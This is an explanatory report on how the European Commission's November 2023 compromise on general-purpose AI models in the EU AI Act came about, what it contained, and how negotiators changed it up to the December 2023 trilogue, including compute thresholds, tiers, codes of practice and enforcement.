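# The European Commission's November 2023 compromise on general-purpose AI in the AI Act

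## The positions the Commission had to reconcile

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places heavier duties on uses of AI that can do more harm. In the autumn of 2023, talks on its final wording stalled over large, general models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 19 November 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, circulated a compromise text on what it called general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Commission kept a tiered approach, in which the most powerful models bear more duties than the rest, but softened the rules overall.

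The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position. Their negotiators then agree a final text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission mediating. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for the member states under a mandate from Coreper, the committee of their ambassadors. In a presidency note to Coreper dated 17 October 2023 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), Spain reported on three trilogues since June, asked for a revised mandate for a fourth on 24 October, and planned another for 6 December. Staff from the institutions worked on the text between trilogues.

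The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, contained almost nothing on models. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, attributes this gap to the law's origins in product safety law. The Commission placed the duties on the provider of a finished AI system, much as safety law places them on a manufacturer, and made their strictness depend on the system's use. It expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications. Companies that supplied pre-trained models only had to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that built on them. That was reasonable while most models did one job, such as classifying images. But a developer can build a recipe assistant or a tool for screening job applicants on GPT-4, so the model itself can't be classified by its intended use.

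### The two mandates

The Council was the first to address general-purpose AI. Its 2021 draft, under the Slovenian presidency, left such AI outside the Act unless someone put it to a use the Act covered. The French presidency changed that approach in 2022, and the governments adopted their negotiating mandate under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Article 4b of that text covered general-purpose AI *systems*, meaning usable products such as ChatGPT, rather than the models underneath them. If a system might be used as high-risk AI, or as a component of it, the provider had to meet requirements written for high-risk AI.

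How much Article 4b would have required is debatable. Taylor Wessing describes the Czech proposal as imposing all the high-risk obligations. Kutterer stresses that the governments avoided a clash among themselves by leaving the details to an implementing act, a later technical measure. A provider could also avoid the obligations entirely by excluding high-risk uses in its usage policy, so Article 4b could apply to one of two equally flawed models and not the other.

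Parliament moved more slowly and had time to take ChatGPT into account. It adopted its mandate on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Its members regulated the model directly. They used the term "foundation model", which Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, quotes from the committee text: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Article 28b applied to every such model, including models inside other products and models under open-source licences. In the adopted text, which the legal database EUR-Lex carries, a provider had to do the following before release:

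- identify, reduce and mitigate the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document whatever risks remained;
- use only datasets under proper governance, with checks on sources and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them by methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
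- reduce energy use and waste, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for firms building on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the Act's transparency rules, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

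Parliament's Article 28b had no threshold, so a start-up's first foundation model faced the same obligations as GPT-4. The provider could not avoid them by disclaiming any particular use. The Council's text imposed no obligations on models as such.

### The tiered drafts

In its note of 17 October, the Spanish presidency tried to combine the two approaches by proposing three categories. It called its ideas "landing zones" and had not yet put them into legal language.

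| Category | What put a model or system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently | Document the model and its training; evaluate it against benchmarks; give downstream firms information and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a threshold | All of the above, plus regular external red-teaming, a system for assessing and mitigating risks, and compliance checks through independent auditors or researchers |
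| GPAI systems "at scale" | Provisionally, 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | Regular external red-teaming and a system for assessing and mitigating risks |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. The presidency chose it as a stand-in for capability because, it acknowledged, nobody yet had the tools to predict and measure capability itself. It gave no figure for the threshold but offered a rule of thumb based on the compute that observers expected the best models of 2024 or 2025 to need.

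A model that crossed the threshold would have been presumed very capable. Its provider would have had to notify a new AI Office inside the Commission, and could have argued in the same notification that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could have placed a model below the threshold in the stricter category, for instance after a warning from scientists. Spain also suggested measuring the volume of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model.

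Spain kept the Council mandate's rules for general-purpose systems in high-risk uses but narrowed the exemption for providers that excluded such uses. These providers would now have to detect and prevent those uses.

Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported progress on foundation models at the trilogue of 24 October. Under the October plan, every model still had some duties, but Parliament was giving up the idea that all models should have the same ones. Judging by that plan, Taylor Wessing goes a little far in concluding that Parliament had given up horizontal rules for all foundation models.

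On 5 November the presidency followed with draft legal text. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, every provider of a foundation model would have to supply technical documentation on its performance and limits and show compliance with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, now called "high-impact", would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. A provider that licensed a general-purpose system for risky purposes would have to name the possible high-risk uses and give its customer the information needed to comply. A companion proposal on enforcement came on 7 November. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes it as giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate certain breaches, demand access to a model and impose sanctions.

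The criteria for "high-impact" were still missing. The Council wanted the Commission to set them by secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, arguing that the legislature should make a choice this important. The criteria would determine which companies carried the heavier duties, and without them a company could not tell from the draft whether it was one.

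### The breakdown and the companies' case

Within days the Spanish presidency lost the support of the largest member states. Taylor Wessing dates the breakdown to 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, the technical committee handling the file. Some at the meeting opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended it two hours early. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) dates the breakdown to Friday 10 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) also places the walk-out on that day, but at a technical trilogue, and explains that the Spanish side had no clear mandate. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, also said it happened on a Friday and recalled putting the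 chances of success at "maybe 0% or 10%".

The later date for the walk-out looks better supported. Parliament's staff do not normally sit in Council working parties, so Taylor Wessing may have merged a meeting where governments objected with one where Parliament found that Spain had nothing left to offer.

Taylor Wessing attributes the French, German and Italian governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, chiefly the French start-up Mistral and the German firm Aleph Alpha. The companies argued that American firms already had more computing power, money, data and talent, and that new duties would slow European developers just as they had a chance to catch up. Aleph Alpha had recently obtained a $500 million funding commitment. The companies also saw the tiers as a "regulation within regulation", at odds with a law that regulates uses of AI.

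A tiered approach would have put its heaviest duties on the leading providers, most of them American, and spared smaller rivals. The argument that it would hurt European companies therefore makes more sense as a worry about the future. A European company that caught up would also cross the threshold, and would then face the costs of the upper tier without OpenAI's or Google's revenues.

Aleph Alpha's written position was also milder than the one its government came to defend. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement of 24 October, the company and its co-signatories objected to using compute to divide models into tiers, but not to tiers as such. They argued that a compute threshold does not indicate risk, needs constant updating and is easy to get around. They wanted to divide models by openness instead. All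 developers would document their models and red-team them internally. Those that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties, while closed models would face external red-teaming, risk assessment and independent audits. These duties would have been binding and would have fallen hardest on the closed American models.

Google separately attacked the tiers in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It mainly argued that size measures what goes into a model, not what comes out. If two developers use the same number of FLOPs but only one checks its data carefully and tests constantly for safety, their models will not be equally safe. Small models such as Mistral 7B had performed surprisingly well, so a compute threshold could miss dangerous ones. Google thought user numbers were no better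 a measure, because a handful of users in a critical sector can do more damage than millions making trivial requests, and nobody knows the number until after release. It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, and wanted the Commission to work out the details with industry and experts in a code of practice.

These are fair criticisms of compute as a measure of risk, but the presidency had offered it as a provisional measure of capability, with a right of rebuttal and a power to include models below the threshold. Google also accepted that capability rises with scale when architecture, training method and data stay constant, and it admitted that its preferred tests were not yet commonly established. Waiting for them would have meant no upper tier for some time. Google was nevertheless prepared to discuss a special regime for the most capable models, which the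 three governments were about to refuse.

### The Franco-German-Italian non-paper

On Saturday 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, an informal negotiating document, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn. The three governments started from the principle that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", so they wanted rules to apply to general-purpose systems once they are available for specific applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", drawing on principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process.

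The mandatory part was the model card, a short document that every developer would publish for each foundation model, explaining how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The card's contents would follow best practice among developers. The governments gave as examples the number of parameters, intended uses, results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public.

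No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency commitments during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, "a sanction system could then be set up", after an analysis and an impact assessment. The governments also opposed the presidency's central idea, a two-tier approach for foundation models.

The non-paper's best argument is its objection to untested norms. Spain itself had conceded that the tools for measuring capability did not exist and that knowledge of systemic risks was still developing. Legislators who write detailed duties in those conditions may fix the wrong ones in law, and a mistaken rule hurts small developers more than large ones. On this view, legislators should see what works in developers' own practice before making it compulsory. The principle of regulating applications is also persuasive, since the same model can be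 harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

That argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model. The Act makes a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model answer for a high-risk system, but the firm did not choose the training data and usually cannot retrain the model. It can only test the outputs and filter some of them. If the model treats certain applicants worse, a good model card might warn the firm, but no one upstream would have to fix the problem. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to place all burdens on downstream developers, and added that model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts. Small firms seem to have agreed. By the centre's account, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted requirements on foundation models, while model developers in the trade association DigitalEurope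 argued against two tiers.

Stanford CRFM also challenged the claim about cost. It considered possible disclosures, such as compute, model size, evaluations and permitted uses, and judged that most would add minimal cost because developers already hold the information. The estimate was informal, left out legal staff, and did not cover the heavier duties of an upper tier. It suggests that the real disagreement was not about basic transparency, and the three governments had themselves proposed compulsory model cards.

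Kutterer responds to the charge that rules for models abandon the risk-based approach by arguing that systemic risks, by their nature, do not belong to any single use. A law that covers only applications holds nobody responsible for them.

Parliament still wanted rules for foundation models in the Act itself. On 15 November its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the file, said moving the matter to implementing acts might unblock the talks, but delegating was "not the desired scenario". The Council's working party was due to discuss foundation models on 21 November, and the only trilogue still scheduled was on 6 December. The Commission circulated its draft the day after the non-paper.

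## What the Commission's draft said

After the political deal of December 2023, Kutterer still described the Commission's text as not publicly available. Most outsiders knew it from a report by the news site Euractiv and from summaries by law firms and associations. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, wrote one of the fullest summaries.

By that account, the Commission dropped the term "foundation model" and referred instead to "GPAI models" and "GPAI systems". Taylor Wessing considered these equivalent to the old terms "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI", so the change of name did not by itself exclude any model from the rules.

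Every provider of a GPAI model would have to document in a model card how the model worked, as the three governments had proposed the day before. Providers of models with systemic risk would have extra monitoring duties, and computing power would be the first measure of that risk. The Commission would also draw up codes of practice, which Taylor Wessing describes as non-binding guidelines that a company could follow to show compliance, for instance when writing its model cards. DLA Piper links the codes to the transparency duties for all GPAI models, while the policy newsletter Digital Watch mentions them only for models that pose a systemic risk. Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions.

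The German internet industry association eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2023) presents the text as the Commission's response to the Franco-German-Italian non-paper, but only part of it can be, because the tiers were older. The Commission had suggested two tiers orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to a newsletter's account relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). A Parliament official also told TIME that the two-tier idea came from the Commission. The model cards and the codes look more like the response to the three governments.

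### The version in the Council's files

The earliest full text available is Annex I of a note that the Spanish presidency sent to Coreper on 28 November (Council of the EU document 16097/23). Annex I is probably a later version of the Commission's draft. Its definition of a GPAI model is almost identical to the one that DLA Piper quotes from the text of 19 November. Both definitions refer to training with "self-supervision at scale" and apply "regardless of the way the model is released on the market". Annex I adds that developers can integrate the model into many downstream products, and it excludes research and prototyping before release. The two texts' definitions of a GPAI system also match.

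A draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), has the same title as Annex I, the same lettered articles and much of the same wording. Its drafters marked in bold their changes to "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had produced at least two versions by then.

All this is still an inference, because the presidency did not name the Commission as the author of Annex I. It described a technical-level compromise that took account of the governments' latest feedback, so Spain may have altered parts of the text. The exact thresholds and many of the duties below appear in Annex I but not in the summaries of the 19 November text, so they may have been new.

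### How a model would enter the upper tier

Annex I defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced GPAI models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier on its release may be well behind it a year later. The text requires the Commission to keep its list of models with systemic risk up to date but contains no procedure for removing a model from it.

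A systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models that could do serious harm to products, capital, services and society as a whole. The definition mentions national security, public policy and public health. Kutterer asks whether the word "specific", which the negotiators kept in December, excludes risks that smaller models also pose, even once those risks become systemic. For example, small models can be biased, but if most recruitment software ran on one large model, that model's bias would affect applicants across the whole labour market.

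Article A lists three grounds for classifying a model as one with systemic risk:

- **Capability:** the model has high-impact capabilities, according to suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks.
- **Reach:** the model has a significant impact on the EU's internal market because of how widely businesses use it.
- **Decision:** the AI Office decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

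Because capability and market impact are hard to measure, the draft set a numerical threshold for each. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 FLOPs, and to have a significant market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU had access to it. The Commission could update both thresholds.

Kutterer traces the compute figure to a July 2023 paper on frontier models, which offered 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off. That threshold may have covered no model on the market in late 2023. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker said in a statement of 9 December (Hacker (2023)) that he knew of only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above even 10^25, a tenth of that figure.

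The 10,000-user figure came from Spain's October plan, but Annex I applied it to models instead of systems and dropped the alternative test based on end users. Stanford CRFM also wanted the upper tier to depend on demonstrated impact, and it listed the number of paying customers among the possible measures because every provider already knows it. But it would have let the AI Office set the threshold, and it conceded that some measures of impact are harder to track for open models. The 10,000-user test has the same problem, because a company that downloads a model's weights from a public website may never register with anyone.

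An annex listed further criteria for decisions by the AI Office: the number of parameters or the size and quality of the dataset, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks. This third ground could offset some of the weaknesses of the two numbers if the AI Office had enough staff and information to use it.

Under Article B, a provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability or the reach criterion. In the same notification, it could argue that its model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider could not substantiate that argument, the model went into the upper tier. If a provider did not notify the Commission, the Commission could designate the model on its own initiative. Kutterer compares the rebuttal to the one in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, and suggests that legislators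 included it because they knew so little about the risks of such models.

Under the two-week period, the Commission might have heard of a model only once the public was using it. A developer can pass a compute threshold months before release, but the definition of a GPAI model excludes development work before then.

### An example

Take a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and suppose that its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token: two to run the text through the model and four to work out the corrections. Training then takes about

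6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOPs.

That is less than a third of the compute threshold. But the model has 12,000 registered business users in the EU, which is above the user threshold, so the developer still meets one of the two presumptions.

The model's place in the upper tier depends on whether meeting one ground is enough. Article A lists three grounds separated by semicolons, with no "and" or "or" between them. Article B suggests that they are alternatives, because it requires notification when a model meets "(a) or (b)", meaning capability or reach. Requiring all three would make little sense, since every classification would then need a separate decision from the AI Office. Other passages suggest that both capability and reach are required. The ground for AI Office decisions refers to capabilities or impact equivalent to those of "points a) and b)", and the definition of a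 GPAI model with systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities without mentioning reach.

Reading the grounds as alternatives fits the procedure better, and would give the developer two weeks to notify. The developer could also make a strong argument that, if systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, a model without those capabilities cannot pose a systemic risk, however many businesses use it. If the Commission had accepted that argument, the reach criterion would have had almost no effect of its own.

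This developer might still have lost, because falling below 10^26 FLOPs only meant that the Commission could not presume high-impact capabilities. An evaluation could still find them. If Hacker was right about how few models exceeded 10^25, a model at three times that level would have been among the largest in the world in late 2023, and probably among the most capable. Under the lower threshold that the negotiators adopted in December, its compute alone would have been enough to presume high-impact capabilities.

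### Duties on models and systems

Article C applied to every GPAI model, whatever its size. A provider had to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools;
- keep technical documentation up to date, including the training process and the results of the evaluation;
- tell firms that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties, unless the information was already widely available;
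- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying works whose owners have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office;
- mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them, as far as this is technically feasible.

The presidency told the ambassadors that the proposal contained "only very limited obligations". That is fair compared with Parliament's Article 28b, but the duties went well beyond a short model card. The documentation had to cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the compute and hardware used in training, the main design choices, and the origin and selection of the data. Where applicable, it also had to describe red-teaming and fine-tuning. Model cards appear in Annex I only in a footnote with a request for a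 recital on their possible use.

Stanford CRFM expected only three of the disclosures on its own list to cost more than a minimal amount: data sources, the data summary, and risks with their mitigations. It acknowledged that lawyers might have to review the data sources, because disclosing them could expose a developer to liability. That could be a serious worry for a company that had trained on copyrighted works without permission, but this objection is separate from the one about paperwork.

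Article D added four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers had to help the Commission prepare the codes of practice, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Annex I left out the external red-teaming and independent compliance checks proposed in Spain's October plan, so oversight would have relied mostly on providers' own risk assessments until the AI Office chose to examine the risks itself.

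The codes of practice in Article E were to spell out these general duties. They would settle, for example, how detailed the summary of training content should be, and would identify the types of systemic risk and the measures for managing them. The Commission could invite providers and national authorities to help draft the codes, while civil society organisations could "support the process". Providers without a systemic-risk model would take part only in the sections on transparency and the marking of outputs, unless they asked to join the full code.

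A code would have been non-binding but would still have had some legal force. Once the Commission had approved it, a provider that followed it would enjoy a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would start by assuming the provider complied with the duties the code covered. A provider could refuse to sign, but it would then have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting those duties. Annex I allowed "self- or co-regulatory instruments" as evidence of compliance, so a company might have relied on the G7's voluntary code. The draft set no deadline for the codes and did not specify what would happen if nobody finished one.

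A draft recital would also have helped very large online platforms and search engines, which already have to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. A model built into such a service would have been presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerged that the Digital Services Act did not cover.

Article Z dealt separately with GPAI systems. If another firm was building such a system into a high-risk product, the provider had to give that firm everything it needed to comply. If customers could use the system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, the provider had to list the high-risk uses in its instructions and meet an adapted version of the requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission would write the adapted version within 18 months, a provisional deadline. A general chatbot that an employer could use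 to rank job applicants would probably fall under this second rule. A provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses had to back the exclusion with technical measures, such as making the system refuse certain prompts.

### Supervision and fines

Taylor Wessing noted that the November text contained no sanctions. They appear in the later note from the Council of the EU, in a separate chapter on enforcement in Annex II. Their absence from the November text may mean little, because the Commission's drafters may have put enforcement in a separate proposal, as Spain had.

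Only the Commission could enforce the rules on GPAI models, and it would entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities could ask it to act, and a firm with a contract to use a model could complain about the model's provider. The scientific panel could send an alert if it suspected that a model posed a concrete risk at EU level or belonged in the upper tier.

The AI Office would normally begin by reviewing documents. If these were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it could demand access to the model through a programming interface. Akin describes Spain's 7 November proposal as requiring red-team tests of high-impact models. Annex II, by contrast, only gave the AI Office the option of testing a model after release. If an evaluation raised serious and substantiated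 concern about a systemic risk, the Office could require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission could fine providers that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, withheld information, refused access or ignored a required measure. The draft left the maximum fine undecided, at "[X]%" of worldwide annual turnover. Fines would begin only one year after publication of "the necessary implementing acts", the Commission's detailed rules, and that period was provisional. The text did not specify which acts these were, so a delay in writing them could also have delayed the fines.

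### What each side got

The member states kept the idea behind their Article 4b in the rules for GPAI systems. They would also have had considerable influence over later changes, because Annex I used implementing acts to update the thresholds and approve the codes. Implementing acts involve governments more closely than the delegated acts that Parliament preferred. In return, the governments would have had to accept duties on models themselves and let the Commission, rather than their own authorities, enforce those duties.

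The Commission's draft gave Parliament binding duties for every GPAI model, and the public summary of training data that Parliament had demanded now covered all content, not just copyrighted works. The draft also put the classification criteria in the Act itself, as Parliament had asked after Spain's draft of 5 November. Parliament lost mostly on substance. Annex I required only upper-tier providers to mitigate risks, whereas Article 28b had required this of all providers, and the definition of systemic risk did not mention fundamental rights, the environment or democracy. The draft also dropped the duties on data governance, energy use, quality management and registration, though the presidency asked the ambassadors whether the codes for the upper tier could cover measurements of energy consumption.

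The November text included the model cards that France, Germany and Italy wanted and some of their self-regulation, in the form of codes that companies would help to write. It did not meet their main demands. Annex I had the two tiers they opposed, and under Annex II even a single negligent breach could lead to a fine once the waiting period was over. The reach criterion could also have hurt the companies that the three governments wanted to protect. If the grounds in Article A were alternatives, a European start-up with a small, cheap model would have had to notify the Commission once it had 10,000 business customers, while an American laboratory with a far larger model and fewer customers might have had no presumption to rebut.

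## How the negotiators received and changed it

The negotiations were closed to outsiders, so accounts of the three weeks after 19 November rest on press reports with mostly unnamed sources, leaked drafts, and notes from the Spanish presidency to the other governments. These documents show fairly well what the text contained on a given day, but they rarely show who proposed a change or what the other side got in return. The negotiators were also settling the rest of the Act, including police use of facial recognition, and a draft of the general-purpose AI rules would not reveal whether a change had been traded for a concession elsewhere in the Act.

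In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) argued that this secrecy favoured large technology companies, because only well-connected lobbyists could follow the talks and intervene. The leaks reduced that advantage a little, since campaigners and academics also learned enough to intervene.

### From the first meeting to the new mandate

Members of Parliament met representatives of the Council and the Commission on 21 November to discuss the Commission's draft. They reached no agreement, but according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the text appeared to have become the new basis for negotiations. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reported that the governments planned to look for a common position two days later. They evidently did not find one, because France, Germany and Italy still opposed the tiers the following week.

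Parliament set out its terms in a working document of 24 November. According to DLA Piper, its members could accept codes of practice only as a complement to transparency duties for all foundation models, and only if small and medium-sized companies, civil society and academia drafted them. Annex I of the Council note of 28 November gave civil society only a supporting role, and the draft of 6 December did not change that. Parliament secured binding duties but not its demand about who would draft the codes.

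A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and standards for reducing environmental impact for models with systemic risk. They also suggested classifying models by criteria that could change with the technology, and excluding models used in basic research. The presidency answered that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

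That answer is hard to reconcile with the note the presidency sent to the ambassadors the next day, which proposed binding duties for every model and fines for breaches. Spain did not yet have a mandate to offer this, so it may have kept to the three governments' position in the meeting while asking all the governments for permission to depart from it. Agence Europe may also have confused the non-paper's codes of conduct with the Commission's codes of practice.

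On 27 November Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, urged France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying and not to give in to the industry's claim that the Act would stifle innovation. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government. Bareis quotes their warning that if the law left out foundation models, people would see a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure".

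Six industry groups, including BSA, CCIA and the Developers Alliance, wrote to the negotiators on 27 November. Agence Europe reported that they complained of "divergent and unclear scopes and definitions", asked for "a process of co-regulation", and opposed new requirements on the use of copyrighted training data. Their request did not go as far as the three governments', since co-regulation presupposes some law. Every later version still included the copyright duties. Nothing in the record links any of these letters to a particular change in the text.

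In its note of 28 November, the Spanish presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept Annex I and how much further they would move towards Parliament's position. It asked about measuring energy consumption under the codes and about exempting open-source models without systemic risk. It also asked where they would accept delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, instead of implementing acts. The note lists six provisions where the two institutions disagreed about which type of act to use, five of them in the new rules on general-purpose AI. The presidency intended to insist on implementing acts but told the ambassadors that it would probably have to concede some.

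The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on Friday 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. The three governments had not obviously changed their minds. On the day of the trilogue, Eunews (2023) reported that they were still calling for codes of conduct and that generative models were the main obstacle among three unsettled chapters.

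### The December trilogue

The trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours. Expectations were so high that the Council's website mistakenly announced an agreement, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). When the negotiators paused, one participant told Reuters, "We are exhausted. We cannot go on like that."

By then the negotiators had provisional terms on models. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters saw a leaked proposal to exempt free and open-source AI from the Act unless, for example, it was high-risk or served a banned purpose. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays Euractiv's account of a compromise document that set a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the figure in Annex I.

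The talks then stalled over law enforcement. They resumed on the morning of Friday 8 December and ended in a deal shortly before midnight. Agence Europe wrote that the Council had the upper hand on that last day, when the negotiators discussed banned practices and national security. Parliament may have given way on these issues partly because it was satisfied with the rules on models, but the public record does not show whether it did so for that reason.

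Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes that in the deal, the negotiators settled the last topics at the level of "principles" and left the full drafting for later. However, they already had detailed articles on models.

### What changed between the drafts

Much of the 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, went into Articles 51 to 56 and Annex XIII of the adopted Act.

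| Clause | Annex I, 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^26 FLOPs | More than 10^25 FLOPs, counted cumulatively | As in the December draft (Article 51) |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption of significant market impact, a separate ground for the upper tier | One criterion when the Commission considers designating a model | As in the December draft (Annex XIII) |
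| Evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols | All providers | Upper tier only | Upper tier only (Article 55) |
| Adversarial testing | Describe it in the documentation, where applicable | Duty for the upper tier | Duty for the upper tier (Article 55) |
| Energy consumption | No duty | Reporting duty for the upper tier; an entry in every model's documentation | Entry in the documentation only (Annex XI) |
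| Open-source models without systemic risk | No exemption | Exempt from most duties, but not from the training summary | Exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or training summary (Article 53) |
| Updating the compute threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts | Delegated acts (Article 51) |
| Codes of practice | Following an approved code creates a presumption of conformity | Providers may rely on codes until a harmonised standard exists; only the standard creates the presumption | As in the December draft (Articles 53 and 55) |

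Three of these changes, on energy, open source and delegated acts, match questions Spain had put to the ambassadors on 28 November, so the Council had probably prepared them as concessions. The questions did not cover a lower compute threshold or compulsory adversarial testing. Parliament's negotiators had asked for testing the day before, so that duty probably came from them.

The drafts do not identify who lowered the threshold. It was most likely lowered because 10^26 would have left the upper tier empty, or nearly so, when the law took effect. In December 2023, Hacker could name only a few models above even 10^25. Once business users alone no longer qualified a model for the tier, compute was the only automatic test left, and it had to cover at least some existing models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) later stated that the threshold was meant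 to capture the most advanced models. That purpose rules out a figure no model had reached, but it doesn't explain why the negotiators chose 10^25 over, say, 3 × 10^25.

Agence Europe converted the figure into "10 yottaflops", a unit of computing speed, but the threshold is for total computation, however long training takes. The December draft added the word "cumulative", which also makes it harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

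Annex I left unclear whether a model had to meet all the criteria to enter the upper tier, but under the December draft meeting "any" of them was enough. User numbers now matter only when the Commission assesses a particular model. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes this as an overall assessment that also covers training data, autonomy and access to tools. Under the same recital, providers can ask for a reassessment after the Commission designates their model, an option Annex I did not include.

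The negotiators also rewrote the definition of systemic risk. Annex I had referred to harm to products, capital, services and society. The December draft added fundamental rights, and a proposed recital listed many examples, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to self-replicating models, discrimination and disinformation. But the draft still required both a significant market impact due to the model's reach *and* actual or foreseeable harm. The final definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, replaced "and" with "or". The provider of a very capable model with few customers could have argued under the December wording that the model posed no systemic risk, but under the adopted wording foreseeable serious harm can be enough, provided that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale.

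Lower-tier providers no longer have to evaluate their models by standardised methods, but they still have to document their testing and its results. Press reports differed on the energy rule. Euractiv reported that it covered all models, while Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* mentioned it only for the upper tier. Both had a basis in the December draft, which required upper-tier providers to report energy use and all providers to include it in their models' documentation. Only the documentation requirement remained. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four upper-tier duties, on evaluation, risk mitigation, incidents and cybersecurity, and none on energy. Since lower-tier open-source models are exempt from the documentation, their providers don't have to record energy use.

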